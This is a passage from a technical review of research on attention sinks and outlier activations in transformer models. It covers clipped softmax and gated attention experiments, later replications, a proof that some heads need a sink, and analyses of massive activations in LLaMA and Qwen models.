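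An appendix to the 2023 paper contains direct evidence that normalization helps determine the size of outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained two models with ordinary softmax and changed only how they handled normalization. In a 125-million-weight version of OPT, they applied weight decay, which pulls values towards zero during training, to the LayerNorm scale $\gamma$. In the vision transformer, they added a LayerNorm directly after the patches enter the model.

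| Model with ordinary softmax | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Result at full precision | Result in W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, standard | 340 | 1,777 | perplexity 15.84 | perplexity 21.18 |
| OPT, weight decay on $\gamma$ | 88 | 2,080 | perplexity 15.96 | perplexity 39.46 |
| ViT, standard | 359 | 1,018 | accuracy 80.75% | accuracy 69.24% |
| ViT, extra LayerNorm | 81 | 24.5 | accuracy 80.98% | accuracy 79.62% |

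In both cases the largest activation fell by about three quarters, and the models performed about as well at full precision. The extra LayerNorm also made the vision transformer easy to quantize, but in OPT kurtosis stayed high and quantization did more damage than before, so a smaller maximum does not guarantee that the distribution is harmless. Bondarenko and colleagues added the LayerNorm because they saw distinct outliers in the vision transformer right after the patch embeddings, before any attention or feed-forward block. Outliers can therefore arise without the feed-forward block of a previous layer. Their hypothesis could still be right, because gradients from later heads can shape the embeddings too.

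### Why the gap keeps growing

If a moderate gap is enough, the argument for very large outliers depends on step four, in which training never stops pushing them higher. That push weakens quickly as the sink's share of attention approaches 100 percent. A softmax weight $a$ responds to its own score at the rate $a(1-a)$, which is 0.0099 when the sink has 99 percent of the attention and 0.001 when it has 99.9 percent. An and colleagues describe the gradients for a dominant key as steep, but at this point in the chain they are small.

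How fast the gap grows follows from the leak formula. For a small leak, $\varepsilon \approx n e^{-g}$. Close to its minimum, the loss typically rises with the square of the unwanted output, and thus with $\varepsilon^2$, so the gradient on $g$ is proportional to $e^{-2g}$. Plain gradient descent then gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \propto e^{-2g}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t + \text{constant}$$

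*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) proved this growth rate for a simplified one-layer transformer. At that rate, ten times as much training widens the gap by 1.15, and cutting the leak from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about a hundred times as much training.

They compared the prediction with a small transformer trained on artificial text. Each character determined fixed probabilities for the next, except after any of three trigger characters, where the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The attention head was useful only at the triggers. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value vector shrank during training. The two changes reinforced each other, because a smaller value vector made attending to the start token more useful, and more attention to the token increased its value vector's effect on the loss. The model's predictions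 were nearly optimal after 1,000 training steps, but the logit gap kept growing, as step four predicts, and levelled off at around 100,000 training steps.

However, this one-layer model had an attention sink but no extreme values in the residual stream, and the same was true of two-layer models. In three-layer models trained with Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, the length of the start token's vector grew linearly throughout training. When Guo and colleagues switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, the sinks remained but the extreme vectors disappeared.

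They suggest that the gradient on the start token's vector always points in the same direction, but normalization shrinks it as the vector grows. Plain gradient descent would then take smaller and smaller steps. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a tiny but steady gradient would produce steps as long as those from a large one, and the vector would keep growing at a constant rate. Bondarenko and colleagues had pre-trained all their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

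OLMo-7B, a language model with published training checkpoints, behaves similarly. Guo and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector in layer 24 grew linearly over training. The logit gap also grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but they consider the evidence that it grew logarithmically inconclusive. If it did, training for ten times as many steps makes the vector roughly ten times as long but adds only about 1 to the gap. In that case, the outlier grows far beyond its benefit to the head, and much of its size is due to the optimizer.

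Later authors cite the 2023 argument with similar reservations. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the no-op theory explains why sinks emerge but not the numerical mechanisms that sustain them. *Underscoring the Problem* (October 2026) lists the lack of an easy way to attend to nothing as a partial cause of outliers.

### A proof that some heads need a sink

Step one has better support. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B behaves as this step describes. The head attends to various tokens in computer code, but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened the model's predictions on code but barely affected them on Wikipedia. This shows that a head can abstain by using a sink, but not that it had no alternative.

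Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one kind of task there is none. The task imitates heads like the one in Llama. Every text begins with a start token and contains exactly one trigger token at a random position $j$. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark it as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining coordinates hold random content (the start token has none). At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. At every other position it must output zero:

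$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For instance, if the trigger is the fourth token, the correct output at that position is the average of tokens two, three and four. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible text, so a model with a low loss has only small errors, even on rare inputs.

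Theorem 1 concerns a single layer with one softmax head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a loss threshold such that every model with loss below it puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the start token at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over random texts. This holds however the weights were obtained.

The proof relies on the head using the same value matrix $V$ (which here includes the output matrix) whether it is active or abstaining. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value is close to zero. In a text with only the start token and one ordinary token $z$, the output at $z$ must also be zero, so the product of $z$'s attention weight on itself and its value $Vz$ is close to zero. Similar bounds hold in longer texts, because extra tokens can only lower the softmax weights of those already present.

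Now suppose that the head, when it should abstain, often gives an ordinary token a weight of at least some fixed $\gamma$. If the loss is $\eta$, the value of that token can have a length of at most $4\eta/\gamma$, which is tiny. As this happens in a substantial share of random texts, there must be two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in a single content coordinate. Place each of them in turn between the start token and the same trigger token $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, whereas the head produces

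$$\alpha_1 V x_{\text{start}} + \alpha_2 V z + \alpha_3 V t$$

and the same expression with $z'$. In both cases the first two terms nearly vanish, so the two outputs can differ noticeably only along the single direction $Vt$. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, one can pick $z$ and $z'$ so that the correct outputs also differ in another direction. The head must then get at least one of them wrong, which contradicts the low loss.

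The head cannot give ordinary tokens small values, because it must use their content at the trigger. The trigger cannot serve as a sink for later positions either, because the head has to output it in full when it is the second token, which requires a large value. Only the start token can therefore serve as the sink.

Ran-Milo points out that this argument applies to any attention mechanism whose weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. The argument therefore does not depend on the exponentials in softmax.

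ReLU attention lacks the first property. It replaces every negative score by zero, keeps the positive ones, and divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting the start token. Theorem 3 gives explicit weights with which one such layer solves the task without any error. The score between tokens $i$ and $k$ is

$$s_{ik} = \text{trigger}_i \times (\text{trigger}_k + \text{ordinary}_k)$$

where each factor is the 0-or-1 coordinate that marks the type of token. If $i$ is not the trigger, all of its scores are zero and so is its output. If $i$ is the trigger, it has a score of 1 with every token except the start token, and division by $j-1$ yields the average. This fixed division is a concession to ReLU attention, which cannot compute averages by itself.

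Ran-Milo also trained models on 16-token texts. In 1,000 test texts with the trigger at the eighth position, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all of its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position, and this varied little between texts. A ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the start token. Larger softmax models, with several heads per layer and residual connections, also developed sinks, but not in every head. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the start token.

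*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports a related contrast for two-layer transformers on another task, in which heads had to continue a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. Sink heads were those that put more than 90 percent of their attention on the first token at positions with random tokens, where there was nothing to continue. Attention with positive weights that sum to one consistently produced more sink heads than versions that dropped the sum constraint or allowed negative weights. The paper connects this with a general tendency of gradient descent to concentrate softmax outputs. That tendency could produce sinks even where a model would work without them, so finding a sink does not prove that the head needs it.

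For deeper models, Ran-Milo's result is much weaker. Theorem 2 guarantees only that, in most texts, at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more positions. It covers stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, and the proof uses only the second token, which can attend only to the start token and itself. In such a stack, the weight of the second token's own content in its final output is the product of its attention weights on itself across the layers. If that attention weight is 0.2 in each of ten layers, the product is $0.2^{10}$, or about one ten-millionth. Ten moderate sinks can therefore suppress the token's content as much as one very strong sink. The theorem rules this out only when the loss is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and no real language model comes close to a loss that low. A real transformer also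 has feed-forward blocks, which could in principle cancel a head's unwanted output.

The proof also relies on a special task, in which a head must sometimes pass on the content of ordinary tokens and must otherwise output zero. Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to similar tasks, such as retrieving one marked token, but leaves open exactly which tasks require a sink.

The theorems also place no lower limit on the size of activations. In the one-layer experiment, no coordinate of any input token was larger than 1 and there was no normalization step, so the wide logit gap had to come from the learned query and key matrices. Even where a sink is unavoidable, the model may not need an outlier to produce it.

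## 2023: the test by retraining with heads that can abstain

To test their hypothesis, Bondarenko and colleagues made two changes to the attention formula, each giving heads a direct way to abstain. They trained BERT, OPT and a vision transformer from scratch with each change and compared them with ordinary versions.

### Clipped softmax

The first change stretches the softmax weights so that the smallest fall below zero, then replaces anything outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest endpoint:

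$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta+\lambda)\,a_{ij} - \lambda;\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,\; \zeta \ge 1$$

The engineer chooses $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ before training. (The paper's symbol for $-\lambda$ is $\gamma$, which is also its symbol for the LayerNorm scale.) A softmax weight below $\lambda/(\zeta+\lambda)$ becomes exactly 0, and a weight above $(1+\lambda)/(\zeta+\lambda)$ becomes 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$ gives ordinary softmax.

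The best BERT model had $\lambda = 0.025$ and $\zeta = 1$, so any token with less than 2.4 percent of the attention got a weight of zero. With this setting, a head can abstain without a sink. If it spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each token gets 0.8 percent, all the weights become zero, and the head adds nothing. Ran-Milo's proof that some heads need a sink does not apply, because it assumes that the weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount.

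Clipped weights also pass no gradient back, so Bondarenko and colleagues expected clipping to stop the outliers from growing. In step four of their hypothesis, a small remaining gradient keeps enlarging them.

### Gated attention

The second change leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = \pi_i \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)}}$$

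Here $x_i$ is a slice of 64 channels from the attention block's input at token $i$. Each head has its own slice and its own $w$ and $b$, which are the same at every position. In BERT-base this adds 65 parameters per head and 780 per layer, about as many as one more vocabulary token would add. The whole model grows by less than 0.009 percent.

A gate reduces the head's output to 1 percent when $w \cdot x_i + b$ is −4.6, so it can nearly turn off a head without large values. But like softmax, it never reaches exactly zero.

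The starting value of $b$ determines how far the gates are open when training begins. Initial gate values from 0.25 to 0.9 worked reasonably well in a six-layer BERT, as did values from 0.1 to 0.5 in the vision transformer. When gates started almost fully open, strong outliers remained, even though the gates could have closed later. A head therefore has to be able to switch off and also learn to do so early enough in training.

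### The main results

BERT-base learned to fill in masked words in 128-token texts from Wikipedia and books for a million steps. OPT-125m, a 125-million-weight version of OPT, learned to predict the next token in 512-token texts from the same collection. The vision transformer learned to classify photographs from ImageNet. Bondarenko and colleagues trained each version twice with different random seeds. They then quantized all weights and activations to 8 bits, except in the final layer of each language model.

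| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | Kurtosis | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| | clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| | gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m (perplexity) | ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| | clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| | gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
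| ViT (accuracy) | ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| | clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| | gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82% |

In BERT, both changes removed most of the outliers and nearly all of the quantization damage. Gated attention did the same in OPT. The modified models were often slightly better at full precision, perhaps because their heads could learn to abstain more easily, but Bondarenko and colleagues were cautious about this gain because it did not appear in every setting.

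The gated BERT in the table uses gates with a small hidden layer, not the simpler gate described above. These gates lengthened training from 93 to 119 hours. With the simpler gate, training took 98 hours, but the largest activation was between 71 and 177, depending on the starting value, and the W8A8 perplexity was between 4.88 and 5.15. Clipped softmax added less than an hour to training.

The figure of 1,294 for ordinary BERT is also fragile. Its standard deviation is 1,046, and it depends on how the weight range is chosen. Bondarenko and colleagues got it with a range wide enough for the largest weight. In an appendix, they instead used ranges that minimise the mean squared error, which clips the largest weights. With those ranges, ordinary BERT reached a perplexity of 6.49 with 6-bit weights and 6.52 with 4-bit weights, both with 8-bit activations.

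Fewer bits thus gave a far better result. The paper attributes this to weight clipping, which happened to shrink the activations as well, from a maximum of 577 to 158. Clipped softmax and gated attention still did better under the same conditions, with perplexities of 4.56 and 4.90 for clipped softmax and 4.71 and 5.02 for gated attention. Their advantage is therefore about two points of perplexity rather than 1,290.

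### Why clipping at zero matters

Clipping at one had almost no effect by itself. With $\zeta = 1.03$ and $\lambda = 0$, BERT's largest activation was 741 and its W8A8 perplexity was 1,469, about the same as with ordinary softmax. This makes sense for a head that abstains through a sink, because the sink's value vector is small and raising its weight from 0.99 to 1 barely changes the output. Clipping at zero removes the unwanted part of the output, which comes from the other tokens, whose weights would otherwise stay above zero and continue to pass gradients.

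How much it helps depends on $\lambda$. The table gives the results for BERT with $\zeta = 1$.

| $\lambda$ | Weights below this share become zero | Largest activation | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 735 | 1,294 |
| 0.003 | 0.3% | 688 | 636 |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 407 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 198 | 7.06 |
| 0.015 | 1.5% | 39 | 4.54 |
| 0.025 | 2.4% | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| 0.04 | 3.8% | 19.8 | 4.65 |

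Bondarenko and colleagues took such results as support for their view that outliers arise when heads push attention weights towards exact zero. But heads can already produce exact zeros at $\lambda = 0.003$. If all the other tokens have equal scores, a logit gap of 5.3 between them and the sink brings each of their weights below the cut-off and removes the head's unwanted output. The largest activation was still 688.

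The outliers shrank mostly as the cut-off rose from 0.005 to 0.015. This range includes about 0.008, the share each of 128 tokens receives when attention is even. Above that value, a head can abstain without a sink or a gap between logits. This ability may matter more than exact zeros themselves.

An experiment on text length fits this reading. Since the average attention weight in a text of $T$ tokens is $1/T$, Bondarenko and colleagues set $\lambda = \alpha/T$ and trained six-layer BERT models on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, with $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 8. Values of 2 to 4 gave small outliers and good perplexity at every length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens outputs zero once $\alpha$ is slightly above 1. Very high values limit how many tokens a head can attend to at once. With $\alpha = 8$ and 32 tokens, the limit is four.

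The vision transformer does not fit this pattern. It divides an image into 196 patches, so an even share of attention is about 0.5 percent. In a shorter training run, $\lambda = 0.003$ reduced the largest activation from 426 to 99, even though its cut-off is below that share. With $\lambda = 0.01$, whose cut-off is above that share, the largest activation was 391.

Gated attention is clearer evidence against the idea that heads need exact zeros. A sigmoid gate cannot produce an exact zero, and the softmax is unchanged, yet gating almost eliminated the outliers in OPT. An easy way to make a head's output very small seems to be enough.

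### Changes to normalization in the same experiments

The modified vision transformers in the main table have an extra LayerNorm directly after the patch embedding, which the ordinary one lacks. The modified OPT models also differ from the ordinary one in that they were trained with weight decay on the LayerNorm scale. The ordinary-softmax results in the paper's appendix showed that each of these changes reduces the largest activation by itself. The appendix also allows comparisons in which only the attention differs. The table gives the W8A8 results, using the best setting for each method.

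| Model | Normalization | Ordinary | Clipped softmax | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | standard | 69.24% | 78.71% | 79.16% |
| ViT | extra LayerNorm | 79.62% | 79.77% | 79.82% |
| OPT-125m | standard | 21.18 | – | 16.25 |
| OPT-125m | weight decay on the scale | 39.46 | 37.22 | 16.02 |

For the vision transformer, the extra LayerNorm accounts for nearly all of the main reported gain. When every model has it, the three versions score within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and their largest activations are all close to 80. The small gain at full precision also nearly disappears, because the ordinary model with the extra LayerNorm reaches 80.98 percent. Without the LayerNorm, changing the attention recovers nine to ten points. Either change alone therefore recovers most of the loss, so these results don't show that softmax is the only source of the outliers.

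The OPT results are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Gated attention reduces the quantization damage with and without weight decay on the scale. It lowers the largest activation from 340 to 36 without the decay and from 88 to 8.7 with it. OPT is also a pre-norm text generator, so it resembles current language models more closely than BERT does.

### Clipped softmax fails on OPT

All the OPT models with clipped softmax had weight decay on the LayerNorm scale, so their best W8A8 perplexity, 37.22, should be compared with 39.46, the baseline with the same weight decay, rather than the 21.18 in the main table. Clipped softmax therefore made little difference at its best setting, and at the four other settings the perplexity was between 43 and 185. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for these results.

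Stronger clipping lowered the largest activation from 106 at $\lambda = 1/512$ to 63 at $\lambda = 12/512$, but kurtosis rose from 5,764 to about 19,700. If a small share $p$ of the values are equally large and the rest are close to zero, kurtosis is roughly $1/p$. A value of 19,700 would mean that about one activation in 20,000 accounts for almost all of the variance. The ordinary activations must have shrunk proportionally more than the largest one, and quantization error depends on the ratio between the two.

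Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, blame the causal mask. The mask, which BERT lacks, lets later tokens see more of the text than earlier ones, so a single $\lambda$ has a different effect at each position. At $\lambda = 12/512$, weights below 2.3 percent become zero. The twentieth token sees 20 tokens, and even attention gives each of them 5 percent, so the head cannot abstain by spreading its attention evenly. At the end of a 512-token text, a head can give nonzero weight to at most 43 tokens. The first token gives itself a weight of one, whatever $\lambda$ is.

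Their remedy makes $\lambda$ depend on the position $t$:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\zeta - \beta}{t-1}$$

For OPT they chose $\zeta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so $\lambda_t$ is $0.1/(t-1)$. The W8A8 perplexity was 18.33, better than the 21.18 of ordinary OPT, and the full-precision perplexity was about the same for both models. However, this setting hardly clips anything. The cut-off is about a tenth of an even share at every position, and at the 512th token a head still needs a logit gap of 8.4 to reach exact zeros. The largest activation was still 241. On OPT-350m, the quantized model with this remedy was much worse than the ordinary one. The causal mask is a plausible reason why clipped softmax failed, but this experiment cannot confirm that explanation because it changes both the position dependence and the strength of the clipping.

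### Repetitions by other groups

Liao and Monz also retrained BERT with a larger batch and a higher learning rate. In BERT-base, the largest activation was 3,857 with ordinary softmax and 79 with clipped softmax, and clipped softmax reduced the W8A8 perplexity from 4,613 to 4.93. BERT-large, with 335 million weights, had much smaller outliers even with ordinary softmax. Its largest activation was 151, which clipped softmax reduced to 41, and quantization raised the ordinary model's perplexity only from 4.84 to 5.54. This surprised them because outliers usually get worse with size, but they had trained BERT-large with a seventh of the learning rate to keep it stable, which may be the reason.

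*Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models* (2024), which proposes another softmax variant, retrained all three models for comparison. Each cell gives the full-precision result, then the W8A8 result.

| Model | Ordinary | Clipped softmax | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | 6.24 → 7.15 | 6.12 → 6.19 | 6.23 → 6.30 |
| OPT-125m (perplexity) | 15.97 → 42.01 | 16.04 → 30.83 | 15.68 → 16.24 |
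| ViT (accuracy) | 76.8% → 74.9% | 76.6% → 75.2% | 69.9% → 67.5% |

The results for BERT and OPT agree with those from 2023, including the success of gating and the weakness of clipped softmax in OPT. But quantization raised ordinary BERT's perplexity by less than one point, compared with well over a thousand in the other two experiments. The size of the problem, and therefore the apparent benefit of the two methods, evidently depends heavily on the details of training. In the vision transformer, neither method reduced the largest activation by more than about 5 percent, and gating lowered accuracy by seven points before any quantization.

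### A cost at full precision

The 2023 evaluation of BERT measured perplexity on texts of the same length as in training. Liao and Monz fine-tuned their models on GLUE, the collection of language tests used in the earlier BERT experiments. At full precision, the average score was 81.7 with ordinary softmax but 68.2 with clipped softmax. Accuracy on MNLI fell only from 83.1 to 81.0, but the correlation with human ratings on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, fell from 85.3 to 41.8.

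They suspected text length, because test sentences are often much shorter than the training texts. On masked words, clipped softmax was slightly more accurate than ordinary softmax in 128-token texts (69.0 against 68.4 percent) but less accurate in 32-token texts (57.0 against 59.4 percent).

The formula shows how this can happen. With $\lambda = 0.025$, a head that attends evenly adds nothing in a text of 128 tokens. In a text of 32 tokens, each weight is 3.1 percent before clipping and 0.7 percent after. The clipped weights sum to 0.225, so a head that should be idle adds almost a quarter of the average value vector. Adjusting $\lambda$ to the length of the text raised the GLUE average to 73.8, eight points below ordinary softmax, so length explains only part of the loss. Liao and Monz did not test gated attention, which has no setting tied to text length.

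### Larger models and fine-tuning

Bondarenko and colleagues also trained gated versions of OPT with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. At 350 million, gating lowered the W8A8 perplexity from 37.52 to 14.42, close to the 13.01 that the gated model reached at full precision. At 1.3 billion, it lowered the W8A8 perplexity from 989.6 to 29.95. The full-precision figure was 12.21, so quantization still more than doubled the perplexity.

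Quantization therefore still harms gated models, and the harm grows with size. It raised perplexity by 3 percent at 125 million weights, 11 percent at 350 million and 145 percent at 1.3 billion. In 8 bits, the largest gated model predicted text worse than the smallest. Yet between the 350-million and 1.3-billion models, the largest activation rose only from 65.4 to 67.2 and kurtosis from 261 to 444, so one could not have predicted such a difference from either measure. These results give reason to doubt Bondarenko and colleagues' expectation that their methods would work equally well in much larger models.

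Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried adding gates to a finished OPT-1.3B. They started each gate at 0.5 and multiplied its output by 2, so that adding the gates did not change the model, and then trained it for 4,000 steps. The largest activation was 50.9 with gates, compared with 79.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Kurtosis was 665 instead of 2,086, and perplexity improved slightly, from 29.46 to 29.18. The gated run also included a penalty on large activations after each feed-forward block. There was no run with the penalty but without the gates, so we cannot tell how much the gates contributed. They also did not quantize the resulting models, so the practical benefit is unknown.

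### How far the test supports the hypothesis

Training choices unrelated to the attention formula also affect outliers. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained models with 6 billion weights and ordinary softmax, varying one or two training settings at a time. Converting the model to 8 bits lowered its average benchmark score by 1.36 percent when the weight decay was 0.001, but by only 0.09 percent when it was 0.1. The number format used during training also mattered. At a weight decay of 0.01, models trained in fp16 lost 1.73 percent, while models trained in bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, lost nothing. With the best settings, a model with 52 billion weights lost about a quarter of a percent.

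Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01, the combination that did worst in this comparison. The gated and clipped models used the same settings, so the settings cannot explain why those models did better, but they may explain part of the outliers' size in the ordinary models. Ahmadian and colleagues used per-token scales, which limit the damage from massive activations, so their results do not prove that their models were free of outliers.

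The retraining experiments show more firmly than correlations from trained models could that the form of attention is a cause of the large outliers in BERT-base and the two smaller OPT models. They give weaker support to the idea that the outliers arise because heads learn to abstain. Bondarenko and colleagues showed examples of heads in the modified BERT models that still abstained, fully or in part, without large outliers elsewhere in the network. In the gated model, the attention weights looked quite different because the gate now performed part of their function. The researchers did not measure how often heads abstained before and after the change, or whether the heads that abstained most were the ones that had depended on outliers.

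## 2023 to 2026: how the first token does this job in large language models

Idle heads in BERT attend to separators, full stops and commas, while those in models that generate text mostly attend to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this pattern while trying to run language models on endless conversations, and introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

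### Models break down without their first tokens

A text generator stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. To limit the size of this store, engineers can keep only the most recent entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that models broke down as soon as the first tokens' entries were discarded. On a 65,000-token book, Llama 2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

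They repeated the test on other models using 400,000 tokens from books. Llama 2-7B stored 4,096 tokens in total, and the others stored 2,048 each.

| First tokens kept | Llama 2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,360 | 460 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |

Keeping a single token was enough for three of the models. Llama 2-7B did better with four, perhaps because its training texts did not all begin with the same token. Falcon's perplexity rose by about half without the first token, while Llama 2's rose several hundredfold.

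Losing a token with little content can do a lot of harm because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. If a head gives 90 percent of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is tiny, discarding that token makes each remaining weight ten times as large. The head's unwanted output also grows tenfold, and the same happens in many other heads.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the sink as Bondarenko and colleagues did that year: a head has to put its attention somewhere, even when no token is relevant. They added that the first token takes this role because every later token in a text generator can attend to it, so training can easily turn it into a sink for all of them.

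In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52 percent of all attention and is the most attended token for 76 percent of head-query pairs, according to *From Attention to Activation*. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) put the first token's share of attention at almost 80 percent for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

### Constant values that the model needs

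The massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues described in 2024 occur on the same tokens. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur on delimiters, and in Mixtral-8x7B on delimiters and words such as "and" and "of". Attention concentrates on these tokens from the layer where the massive activations appear, which in LLaMA2-7B happens between layers 2 and 3.

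These activations have nearly the same values in every text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest varied by about 1 percent.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then either set these values to zero or replaced them with their averages over the 100 texts. They did this only at the layer where the values first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual.

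| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| | accuracy on five tests | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| | accuracy on five tests | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these five tests, so zeroing a handful of large activations left the models no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. The models therefore need the large values, but these values carry no information about the text.

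Zeroing them turns the sink into a more ordinary token, with a different key and a different value vector. The experiment therefore cannot show whether heads fail because they no longer have anywhere to put their attention or because they lose whatever the sink's value vector was adding.

Sun, Chen and colleagues favour an explanation that includes the second kind. In LLaMA2-7B they split each token's attention output into the part that comes from the sinks and the part that comes from everything else. The sinks' part was nearly identical for all tokens and similar across texts. They conclude that the sinks supply a bias, a constant vector that the model adds regardless of the input. Small GPT-2 models with such a bias built in did not develop massive activations. A head that adds a constant is in effect abstaining only if the constant is tiny, so the length of the sink's value vector matters.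 Later measurements, described below, addressed this.

### One feed-forward block writes the spike

In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced where the large values, which they call spikes, come from. They checked what each attention block and each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
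| Llama 2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks, so feed-forward blocks write the spike in all five models. The spike then stays almost unchanged until the late blocks cancel it, because the values that the blocks in between add to the same channels are a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

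In Llama 2-7B, a single feed-forward block in layer 2 serves the heads of nearly all later layers. This changes step three of the 2023 hypothesis, in which a head relies on the feed-forward block of the previous layer.

The feed-forward blocks in these models are well suited to producing extreme values because they multiply two functions of the same input. For a normalized input vector $h$, the output is

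$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in Llama 2-7B it hardly alters the numbers it receives at spike tokens. If we leave it out, every output channel is a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$, which makes it a quadratic function of $h$. In the spike channels, one term of this function dominates:

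$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $s$ is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly channel $k$ responds to it. A vector with 4,096 channels, the width of Llama 2-7B, has a length of 64 after normalization. If $\lambda_k = 1$, a vector in a random direction produces an output of about 1, while one whose cosine with $s$ is 0.8 produces $(0.8 \times 64)^2$, or 2,621. Ordinary weights can therefore make the output more than a thousand times larger for one direction than for another.

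The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all spike channels in a model, which explains why these channels spike together. The ratio between two channels' spikes should therefore stay fixed at $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, however large the spikes are. In the 2024 measurements, the four massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B example were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the larger pair belongs to one sink token and the smaller pair to the other, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68, nearly equal, as predicted.

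### A correction for other models

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the approximation that SiLU leaves the first token's vector unchanged. They compared the vector before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. Llama 2-7B came close, with a cosine of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81, while Qwen2.5-1.5B had 0.23 and 0.16. They judge that the approximation roughly holds only for Llama 2-7B.

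They instead trace the spike to one channel of the block's input, which is channel 894 in Llama 3.2-1B. In one example, this channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. Every other channel was below 2 in size at the first token. They then took random vectors, moved the largest number in each to a chosen channel, and fed them to the block. The output contained massive activations of up to about 400 when the chosen channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742.

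For a large value $x$ in the special channel, they proved that the output approaches

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, w_j$$

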